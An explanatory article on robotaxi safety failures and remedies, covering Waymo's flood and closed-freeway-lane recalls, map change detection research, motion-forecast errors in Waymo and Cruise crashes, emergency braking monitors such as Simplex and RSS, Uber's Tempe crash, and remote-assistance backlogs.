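A warning also covers a whole area, and forecasters usually count it as correct if a flash flood occurs anywhere inside it. Suppose the area contains 1,000 low-lying stretches of road and 20 of them flood. The warning counts as correct, but any one of those stretches had only a 2% chance of flooding. A fleet that avoided all 1,000 would lose the use of 980 dry stretches.

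A forecast for each road would reduce this waste, but it would need more than a rainfall estimate. Clogged drains made the Atlanta flood worse, water came up through manholes on Oak Street, and tides threatened San Francisco's low-lying streets even without rain. The forecast would also have to account for the height of the road, the state of the drains and the level of nearby water, and update within minutes.

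Waymo's map changes after April 20 show that it can mark roads with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain. It has not said whether it forecasts water depth street by street, which would require a much more complex tool than a list of risky roads.

The cars could supply some of the missing information. Waymo has already used its fleet to map fog, and a car that stops for water locates the flood more precisely than any regional alert does. If the first blocked car on Oak Street had closed that stretch on every other car's map, the others could have taken a different route. Barmann reports that several Waymo cars had apparently stalled on the street that morning, so either no such closure took effect or it came too late for them.

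### What each choice costs

The San Antonio car was empty when it drove into deep water, so Waymo lost only the vehicle, which took four days to recover. A passenger in the same car could have drowned. Waymo or local reporters described three cars stranded in San Antonio and Atlanta as empty, but Knudsen was riding in a Waymo car during a flood.

Stopping is usually much safer for the passenger, but it causes problems for other people. Knudsen's normal 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. On Oak Street, one stopped car made a traffic jam worse for everyone behind it, and a blocked lane could also delay a fire engine. These problems get worse when many cars stop in the same storm, because they block the remaining open lanes and need help from the same remote staff. A rule that evaluates each needless stop separately, as the earlier 1% threshold does, will therefore underestimate the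 harm from stopping during a city-wide flood.

Suspending service avoids both problems but cancels many trips that would have gone well. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week in ten major cities in May. That averages about 7,000 trips per city per day. If a one-day pause in one city prevented five stranded cars and no other harm, each stranding would have to be at least as bad as about 1,400 cancelled trips to justify the pause.

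The possibility of a death changes the calculation. Suppose each cancelled trip loses $20 in value and a death counts as a $10 million loss. A day's pause then costs $140,000, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a death by more than 1.4 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible in a severe storm if the fleet's cars may drive into a creek, but less plausible if they reliably stop before the water and get out of the way.

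On December 1, Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on pavements, suspended operations across Los Angeles, and DoorDash stopped deliveries in parts of the city, while Uber continued and offered free rides worth up to $40 to and from shelters. If Waymo paused its service, some of its usual passengers could therefore travel with human drivers instead, which would make the pause less inconvenient but also reduce its safety benefit. The Straits Times' *Storm pounds Southern California, triggers widespread flooding* reports that the same storm stranded human drivers in submerged cars. Nobody has published how many miles robotaxis and human drivers covered on flooded streets, so it is impossible to say which are more likely to get stuck.

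A service pause also has to take empty cars off the road. On the night of November 18, while the service was closed, some empty Waymo cars drove around San Francisco to reach charging stations. The car that ended up in Salado Creek was also empty, so refusing bookings would not have saved it unless Waymo had also parked it.

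## When maps and motion forecasts contradict the road

Two recalls over crashes in 2023 involved cars from Cruise and Waymo that hit vehicles they had already detected, because the software wrongly predicted how those vehicles would move. The evidence that maps cause similar failures is weaker. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past signs and cones into closed freeway lanes in 2026, but Waymo has not disclosed whether the map contributed. The public record of the 2026 floods doesn't show a weather alert overriding a car's sensors.

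### The freeway entries of April and May

A stored map shows a freeway lane as open until someone updates it, so during a temporary closure the map can contradict the cones on the road. On April 11, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 five more cars did the same. Waymo wrote in its amended report on recall 26E035, sent to NHTSA on July 2, that the cars had not recognised the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. The measures didn't prevent seven more entries in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18.

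Waymo gave two possible causes for the May entries, and they call for different repairs. If a car doesn't recognise a construction zone, better perception or advance notice of the closure could help. If it wrongly prioritises avoiding another hazard, it may enter a lane it has correctly identified as closed. For example, the software might estimate a 5% chance of a crash if the car stays in its lane and assign a crash a penalty of 100, which gives staying an expected penalty of 5. If the penalty for entering the closed lane is only 3, the car will enter, however confidently it has detected the cones. Better sensor fusion would not keep the car out in this case, but raising the penalty for entering to 20 would.

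The filing does not name the map as a cause of either set of entries. It describes the Phoenix closures as "pre-planned", so someone knew about them before the cars arrived. Waymo says it has since made operational changes that better identify such closures, which suggests that its earlier process missed some of them or failed to pass them on. Such a gap in the prior information would not prove that the software gave the map more weight than its sensor data. Waymo has not disclosed what the map showed on May 18. A map with open lanes could have led the software to give the cones less weight, but a car with no map could have made the same mistake.

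The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, all able to use freeways without a human driver. Waymo only outlined the remedy in its first report to NHTSA, on June 17. In the July version, it adds that the new software gives construction zones a more appropriate priority and responds better to emergency vehicles near those zones. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car received the update. Waymo does not say whether any car without the update used a freeway in those four days.

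### The November entries and California's order

Closed-lane incidents continued after the remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The last three apparently involved the cars that entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

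California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the agency said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working and one had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway service in all its markets. To get the order lifted, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

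On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways, much as it kept them off flood-prone roads after San Antonio.

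Eleven entries in under six weeks show that the June update left a serious fault unfixed. As with the school buses, the count alone doesn't show whether the rate fell, particularly since Waymo had added freeway service in Austin in September.

Continuing in a closed lane is harder to explain than entering one. At the entrance, a car may detect only a few cones, but farther in it should also detect barriers, parked machinery or workers. A couple who rode through a construction zone in May told CBS News that the car sped up even though there were signs and flashing lights. The software may have missed these cues or given them too little weight. It may also have had no safe option, since stopping among workers and merging back through the cones are both risky.

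### What the utility-pole recall shows about the map

Waymo did name the map in an earlier recall. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. In the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists both the driving software and the map as recalled components, for 672 driving systems. It describes four conditions that together could lead to such a crash:

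- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. The sensors had evidently detected the pole, since the perception system gave it a score.

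Koopman argues in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) that there was no mapping error, and that changing the map was only a workaround. The alley's surface was drivable except where poles stood in it. He thinks the software correctly identified the pole but that somebody had marked utility poles in general as acceptable to hit, though he acknowledges that the second point is speculation.

Koopman is probably right that the score was the more serious fault, because a car shouldn't need a line on a map to avoid a pole it has detected. But the filing doesn't support his claim that there was no mapping error. Waymo wrote that its map updates would ensure the map met its own specifications near poles, which implies that the map had fallen short of them. The map lacked a boundary that would have kept the car away despite the bad score, though it didn't contradict the sensors.

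Waymo repaired both the software and the map, and every car had the new versions by June 6. Either repair should have prevented this crash, but only the software repair would help with a pole that the mapmakers had missed.

### How software detects that a map is out of date

Lambert and Hays (2022), in *Trust, but Verify*, define map change detection as determining when the sensor data and the map no longer agree because the real world has changed. They pair camera images with drawings of the map from the same viewpoint and train networks to detect whether the two match. They built versions for the car's own view and for a view from above.

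Real changes are too rare to provide much training data. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving, recorded over more than nine months, to collect examples. They trained their networks on simulated changes, because a program can easily delete or move a line on a map. The networks could also detect real changes, which is some evidence that generated examples can make up for rare ones.

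A mismatch can appear even when the road hasn't changed. If the car's estimate of its own position is off by half a metre, every lane line will appear half a metre out of place, whereas repainting usually moves only some of them. *RTMap* (2025) therefore describes a system that locates the car, detects changes and builds a new map together. It updates the stored map with combined data from many trips.

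*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) distinguishes detection within one car from detection across many trips. One single-car method uses Dempster–Shafer theory to estimate whether a mapped feature still exists, then sends the result directly to other cars. The review concludes that one car's data are not enough for a complete assessment.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a lane line shown on the map is no longer on the road. Each passing car reports the line missing 70% of the time if it is gone and 5% of the time if it is still there. If the cars' errors are independent, each report that the line is missing multiplies the odds that it is gone by 14.

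| Cars in a row that report the line missing | Chance that it has gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 97.5% |

Waiting for the fourth report before changing the whole fleet's map would be sensible, but the first four cars would have to drive there with the old map. A car that detects cones across its lane can't wait for three others to confirm them, so it should slow down on much weaker evidence than the fleet needs to change the map. A temporary closure can also end before enough cars have passed, and the late update would then show an open lane as closed.

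### An old map as a hint

Some networks build a map of lane lines, crosswalks and road edges from sensor data while the car is driving. Engineers can also give the network an existing map as an extra input. *Mind the map!* (2023) tests this with deliberately altered maps. The sensor data stay the same and the unaltered map provides the correct answer, so researchers don't have to wait for a real road to change.

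A network trained this way could learn to copy the old map, much as Keskar and colleagues' planner learned to rely on the car's recent motion. The problem might not show up in an overall score. If 5% of the lines in a test map are wrong, a network that copies the map exactly gets 95% of the lines right and misses every change. Researchers therefore need to report results for the altered lines separately. They should also test the network with a correct map, to check that it doesn't report changes that aren't there.

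Tests with real road changes are harder to set up. The data collected by Lambert and Hays include such changes, but *Mind the map!* did not use them because the data show only whether the map fits the road, not what the new map should be. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a construction area on a university campus for which its researchers could not obtain a correct map. It calls reliably detecting every local change an open problem.

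*SceneEdited* (2025) sets a fuller task, in which software must update an outdated 3D map using current photographs. Optionally, a separate program can first mark where something has changed. The researchers compare the updated map with the correct one using measures such as the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. In a common form, the Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point in one map to the nearest point in the other, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances.

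The choice between measuring the average gap and the largest gap matters when an obstacle is small. Suppose the correct map has 10,000 points, and the updated map matches it except for a missing barrier made of 50 points, each two metres from the nearest point in the updated map. The average gap from the correct map to the updated one is then only one centimetre, even though a car using the updated map could hit the barrier. The largest gap is two metres.

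None of these tests measures how a planner behaves with a wrong map. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same closed lane in an interactive simulator several times, with a current map, an outdated map and no map, and count how often the car entered the lane. If it entered more often with the outdated map than with no map, the map would be overriding the sensors. Waymo could run this test on its own recordings from US 101.

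### A pickup towed backwards at an angle

A wrong motion forecast leaves less time for correction than a wrong map. On December 11, 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. The filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the sequence:

1. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup backwards.
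2. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it stayed at an angle and stuck out into the travel lane on the right.
3. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and mispredicted the pickup's motion.
4. The front left of the car touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going.
5. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car made the same mistake.

Both cars were empty, the speed differences were small and nobody was hurt. Waymo blames the wrong prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks (*Voluntary recall of our previous software*, 2024).

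Waymo has not disclosed the path its software predicted. One possibility is that it expected the pickup to swing into line behind the tow truck, as an ordinary trailer would. When a vehicle pulls a trailer straight ahead, the angle between them shrinks roughly as

angle = starting angle × e^(−*s*/*L*)

where *s* is the distance travelled and *L* the distance from the hitch to the trailer's wheels. At 30 mph, the pair would cover about 13 metres in a second. If *L* were 3.5 metres, an angle of 20 degrees would shrink to less than half a degree in that time. An angle that stayed at 20 degrees would therefore be strong evidence after one second that the pickup was not following like a trailer. With its wheels turned, it could keep the same angle indefinitely.

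Waymo began installing a software fix nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. The recall covered 444 driving systems. The second collision clearly shows a shared fault, because both cars misjudged the same truck in the same way.

### A bus whose front half disappeared from view

Cruise's collision with an articulated bus in San Francisco on March 23, 2023, shows more precisely how a forecast can displace an observation. Cruise gave this sequence in the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023):

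1. The car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front.
3. The bus began to slow down.
4. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving, and that the rear would follow it.
5. The car began braking too late.

According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car hit the bus at about 10 mph after responding to the predicted movement of the bus's front section instead of the actual movement of its rear section, which was directly ahead of the car.

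Cummings gives a different account in IEEE Spectrum, saying that the software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data. Cruise mentions neither problem and says its software recognised that the bus could bend. Cruise had the car's data, so its explanation of the forecast seems more reliable, although the company had an interest in presenting the error as exceptional. Its cars had driven over a million miles without a human and had no other collision of this kind.

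Remembering the front of the bus was reasonable, because cars need to track things they can't currently detect, such as a child who has walked behind a van. But the bus's two sections are joined, so if the rear slows down, the front must too. Cruise's software apparently used the front to predict the rear's motion without using the visible rear to correct its estimate of the front.

Forgetting a hidden object too quickly can be just as dangerous. Waymo's other recall of November 19, 2026, followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. According to Rivers, the fault was that the car did not stay stopped.

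### When a tracker's predictions keep failing

A tracker should consider whether failed predictions share a cause. An ordinary gate checks each measurement separately, so it can miss a series of moderate errors with the same cause.

Suppose ten measurements in a row each have a *d*² (the scaled gap that a gate checks) of 3. Each passes the 99% gate, whose limit is 6.63, but together they add up to 30. If the forecast were right and the errors independent, the sum would exceed 23.2 only 1% of the time. If all ten errors are also in the same direction, the evidence is stronger, since that happens by chance in only one of 512 series.

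The tracker can respond by increasing the uncertainty it assigns to its forecast, which gives new measurements more weight. For example, a bus travelling at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph) starts braking, slowing by 2 metres per second every second. The tracker measures its speed ten times a second, with a typical error of 0.5 metres per second, and predicts each time that the speed will stay the same. If every measurement has a weight of 10%, the estimate ends up about 1.8 metres per second too high. With a weight of 50%, it is only 0.2 too high, but the random error in the estimate rises from about 0.11 to 0.29 metres per second, so the car is more likely to react to noise.

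Widening the uncertainty doesn't correct the motion model, which still predicts a steady speed. A better tracker runs several models at once and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that the bus will keep its speed and a 10% probability that it has begun to brake. If the measurements match the braking, the probability of braking rises quickly:

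| Time since braking began | Fall in speed | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.6 m/s | 25% |
| 0.4 s | 0.8 m/s | 55% |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s | 90% |
| 0.6 s | 1.2 m/s | 99% |

These numbers are invented and assume independent errors, but they show that a tracker can reverse a wrong forecast before the bus has slowed much. If a long stretch of steady driving had reduced the starting probability of braking to one in a million, the tracker would need 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5 to reach 90%. Engineers can prevent this delay by making the tracker always allow some chance that a vehicle has just changed its behaviour.

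The method works only if one of the models is roughly right. For the towed pickup, the list might have included models for a vehicle driving under its own power and a trailer swinging into line, but not for a truck dragged along at a fixed angle. The less wrong of the two models could then appear almost certain, as can happen with a classifier that has no "none of these" option. The tracker should therefore check whether its best model keeps making large errors. If it does, the planner can keep clear of the space the truck occupies now and allow for the possibility that the truck will brake or stay at the same angle.

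Changing models too readily also causes trouble. Uber's system kept reclassifying the woman in Tempe and never produced a useful forecast of her path. When a tracker reclassifies an object, it should keep the object's recorded positions, because they are still valid evidence of how the object is moving.

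## Emergency overrides, safe stops and remote help

A car can still avoid a crash after a wrong forecast if something outside the planner stops it in time. People who favour this approach accept that learned planners will keep making mistakes in rare situations, so they want strict operating limits, staff who can help a stuck car, and a simpler mechanism that checks the planner's choices and overrules dangerous ones. Engineers can test a short braking program far more thoroughly than a network with billions of weights.

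An emergency override works only if it detects the danger and takes a safer action than the planner would have. Robotaxis have failed at both of these tasks.

### Automatic emergency braking

The most familiar override is automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have. A camera, a radar or both measure the distance to an object ahead and how fast the car is approaching it. Dividing the distance by that speed gives the time to collision. When that time gets short, the system usually warns the driver, then brakes by itself if the driver does nothing.

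A car travelling at speed *v* has to brake at *v*²/(2*d*) to stop just before a stationary object at distance *d*. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), that is 4 m/s² from 50 metres away and 8 m/s² from 25 metres, which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. Braking later can't prevent the collision, but it still reduces the speed of impact.

| Distance when braking at 8 m/s² begins | Speed at impact |
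|---|---|
| 25 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 20 mph |
| 15 m | 28 mph |
| 10 m | 35 mph |
| No braking | 45 mph |

Early braking prevents more crashes but relies on less evidence, so the car will also brake more often for things that aren't there. To reduce these false alarms, engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car brakes. If random errors trigger 1% of checks, the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a million. At ten checks a second, a car going 45 mph travels four metres while waiting for the two extra checks. But a cloud of steam may trigger every check, in which case waiting delays braking without preventing the false alarm.

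### A monitor, a switch and a simple fallback

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to control systems in general. In a driving system it would have four parts:

- a complex controller, such as a learned planner, which normally drives
- a simple fallback that engineers can analyse fully, such as braking within the lane
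- a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still make the car safe
- a switch that hands control to the fallback before it is too late

The monitor only has to check whether the fallback can still stop the car in time, not whether the planner drives well. Suppose the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels two metres between checks. The planner can therefore stay in control as long as the monitor switches to the fallback before the distance to a stationary obstacle drops below 42 metres.

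The calculation depends on knowing how hard the car can brake. On packed snow it might manage only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres to stop. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure would switch far too late. The braking figure is therefore prior information, and it can be wrong for the actual road just as a map can.

### Mobileye's safe-distance formula

In 2017 Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of rules for deciding when a car is in a dangerous position and how it must respond. For one car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

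*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½ *a* ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*_r) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_f)

Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response and then brakes at only *b*_r, while the front car brakes as hard as *b*_f. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

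In one example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car during its response: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car braking from 21 m/s: 21² / 8 | 55.1 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s: 20² / 16 | −25 m |
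| Safe gap | about 40 m |

If the gap shrinks below this distance, the rear car must start braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or more. As long as both cars stay within the assumed limits, the rear car can't hit the front one. RSS has similar rules for sideways gaps, right of way and places with a restricted view.

The safe gap depends heavily on the chosen numbers. It is only 13 metres if the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², and 65 metres for a stationary obstacle with the original numbers. Cautious values also have a drawback, because other drivers will often move into a 40-metre gap in busy traffic, and the car then has to drop back again.

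### Hazards the monitor can't detect

The guarantee covers only objects whose position and speed the monitor has. If the sensors miss a stopped truck, the monitor cannot apply the formula to it. If they detect it at 50 metres instead of 65, a car that brakes at the minimum 4 m/s² will still hit it at about 25 mph. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² will stop in time, so a monitor should use all the braking available when a hazard appears late.

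A monitor that works from the planner's list of objects can't react to a hazard missing from that list. Suppose a planner drives towards one hazard in 1,000, and in half of those cases the hazard isn't on the list. Even a perfect monitor using the same list can prevent only half of the errors. Separate sensors and software would help, as in Mobileye's design with two driving subsystems, provided they don't fail in the same conditions as the planner's.

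A shared list is less of a problem when the error comes after detection, as it did in most of the collisions in Seyam and colleagues' simulations. The San Antonio flood looks like another such case, since NHTSA says cars with the defect "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane. A simple rule against entering such a lane could have used that detection. But RSS's distance formula doesn't cover water depth, so engineers would have had to think of the hazard, write the rule and decide how strong the evidence of deep water must be to trigger it.

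### DriveSafer: checking a learned planner's path

Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, built a related check into DiffusionDrive, one of the planners that Seyam and colleagues had retrained. They first changed what the planner learns:

*L* = *L*_base + λ₁*L*_area + λ₂*L*_collision + λ₃*L*_comfort

The first term is the planner's original training error. The others penalise leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. Each λ sets the weight of one penalty. Together they add the safety term that plain imitation learning lacks.

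They also added a check that runs each time the planner proposes a path:

1. A program makes variants of the planner's preferred path by changing its direction and speed by 5% and shifting it sideways by less than a metre.
2. It adds the planner's second and third choices.
3. It scores every candidate using the map and the predicted positions of other road users.
4. The car takes the safest candidate.

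A small change can be enough because the path covers four seconds, and a car on a highway may travel 100 metres in that time. In one of Sural and Rajkumar's examples, a slight nudge avoids an oncoming vehicle.

The researchers tested the system on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a public benchmark of recorded driving. They counted a planned path as a catastrophic failure if it hit something, left the drivable area or deviated badly from the intended direction.

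| Measure | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a catastrophic failure | 653 | 340 |
| Scenes where the path left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| Collision-avoidance score, out of 100 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Progress score, out of 100 | 82.2 | 84.4 |

Catastrophic failures fell by 48%, and the car made slightly more progress, so the improvement didn't come from overly cautious driving. Most of it came from keeping the car on the road, while the collision score barely changed. This is probably because the map gives the edge of the road directly, whereas avoiding a moving car requires a correct forecast. The forecasts come from a layer attached to the same network, so one mistake can make both the planner and the check wrong.

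The check also needs an accurate map and a position accurate to within a lane. A path through a temporarily closed lane could pass if the map still shows the lane as drivable. Unlike a Simplex design, DriveSafer has no independent fallback, so it chooses the best candidate even if all are bad. Catastrophic failures still occurred in 2.8% of scenes.

Sural and Rajkumar report results only for the two changes together, so it is unknown how much the final check helps on its own. Other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, a weakness it shares with other replay tests. Sural and Rajkumar plan to try the system on a real car next.

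### Uber's suppressed braking

The 2018 crash in Tempe shows what can happen when designers try too hard to avoid false alarms. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB reconstructed how Uber's software classified the woman the car hit and predicted her path.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
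| 3.9 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever its classification of the pedestrian changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history, it treated her as stationary. Once it had labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. At a normal walking pace, she would have moved about four metres sideways, more than the width of a lane, between 5.6 and 2.6 seconds before impact. A simple extrapolation from her positions would have shown her crossing the road.

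The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms, to give the system time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only when that could still prevent a collision.

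The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking at once at 7 m/s², the most the design allowed, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to around 20 mph. She might still have died, but her chance of survival would have been much better.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its driving system was in control, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, varying the woman's movement across 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Although Volvo was testing its own product, the simulations are good evidence that a separate override could have compensated for the planner's mistake.

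Uber removed the one-second delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking that would only reduce the severity of a crash. It also left Volvo's braking on. When Uber replayed the crash with the new software, the system began braking more than four seconds before the time of impact. The changes convincingly fix the software's response to this crash, but a replay can't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily.

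### When the safe stop does the harm

A driving system that can't continue tries to make a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco worsened a woman's injuries while trying to reach one.

A human driver in the lane next to a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it began to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again.

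An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that a side camera had a view of her legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. An override with the same incomplete information would probably have allowed the manoeuvre, because pulling out of traffic after a minor side collision is usually sensible.

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and changed the software so that the car would stay in place after a similar crash. California's DMV had already suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

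Staying put would clearly have been right in that crash. In other situations it causes harm, as when Waymo cars stopped for floodwater and blocked the lanes that were still passable. Cruise's software needed to rule out a person under the car before moving it, and a car stopped at the edge of a flood must determine whether it can back out without hitting anyone.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, should include a minimum level of safety. This would prevent a company from counting every stop as safe. Under the standard, a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, and waits for remote help is arguably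 level 3.

California now asks companies to explain how their cars reach a controlled stop after a system failure. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, this should include moving away from active lanes "to the extent practicable". That wording allows a car to stay where it is after a crash like Cruise's, but the car still has to recognize when it is in that kind of situation.

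### The queue for help in San Francisco

In remote assistance, staff at a distance send a car information its software requests or suggest a path, while the software does the driving. A remote driver steers and brakes the car directly. California sets separate qualification and training standards for the two jobs, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

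Remote help does not suit a hazard that develops in a second or two. If the video link has a 0.3-second delay, a car at 45 mph moves six metres before a remote driver sees the image, and the driver still has to react. Remote staff are more useful when the car has stopped and needs instructions on how to proceed.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. In an explanation quoted in the paper, Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask staff to confirm the choice. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused so many requests at once that answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

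This can happen quickly. Suppose 40 assistants can each handle one request a minute and normally get ten requests a minute between them. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. If requests then fall back to ten a minute, clearing the queue still takes another 20 minutes.

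A stopped robotaxi can add to the queue of help requests by blocking other robotaxis. Smith describes pictures of such blockages, in which staff may have to move one car before they can free the next. In that case, staff should start with the car that is holding up the most traffic instead of answering requests in the order they arrive. Smith says he has observed inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests in the wider industry, and he speculates that they may help explain Waymo's traffic jams.

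He considers two other possible causes. The power cut may also have disabled the wireless networks, which would have kept the cars from receiving any help, or the staff may have suggested paths that the cars' software refused. Letting the car reject advice protects it from a remote worker's mistake, but it can leave the car stuck when the worker is right. Waymo's account points to the backlog instead, although it doesn't give the number of requests or how long cars waited.

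Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. The first change is sensible because a single dark signal might be a faulty light or a detection error, but during a known power cut a car has much less reason to ask for confirmation. The information has to reach the cars in time, and a similar backlog could still follow an earthquake, when the roads may also have changed.

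Koopman therefore wants a full emergency rehearsal in San Francisco. US airports have to hold a full-scale exercise every three years, which can reveal problems as small as a wrong hospital phone number. Smith and the law professor Matt Wansley have called for similar planning, covering lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and robotaxis blocking roads. A rehearsal would show how the whole fleet and its staff behave together, which testing one car at a time can't do.

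### When the police take control of the road

Human instructions can also override the planner, but only if the car recognises and obeys them. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was using a traffic break to hold back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while it cleared debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across the lanes to keep everyone behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says the first traffic break he encountered confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind it.

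A driverless Waymo car tried to pass police patrol cars. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video of the car edging towards a gap and then hesitating before officers closed it. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove on the shoulder. It then stayed behind the patrol cars with the other traffic.

An RSS-style monitor might not have flagged this move. The gap may have been wide enough and the road beyond it empty, since a traffic break is meant to empty the road. The danger was to anyone clearing debris on a road they believed was closed. The car needed to recognise the patrol cars' movements as an instruction to stay back.

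The highway patrol had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Waymo didn't respond to questions at the time, but it had previously said that it works with emergency services and has remote assistance and response teams. Those teams could do little here unless the car asked for help or an officer called, and the officers ended up using their patrol cars to override it.

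The recall on manual traffic control, 26E087, concerns an instruction that the car did recognise. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account of the crash behind it, on May 8, 2026:

1. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one signalled the Waymo car to stop.
2. The car stopped.
3. Cross-traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.
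4. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward.
5. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A car should generally give observations less weight as they age, but not an officer's order to stop, which remains in force until someone cancels it, even if the officer is out of view. The software also needs a way to end the order, or the car could wait at the junction long after the police have left. A new hand signal or clear evidence that the traffic lights are back in control would be enough. If neither comes, the car could ask remote staff.

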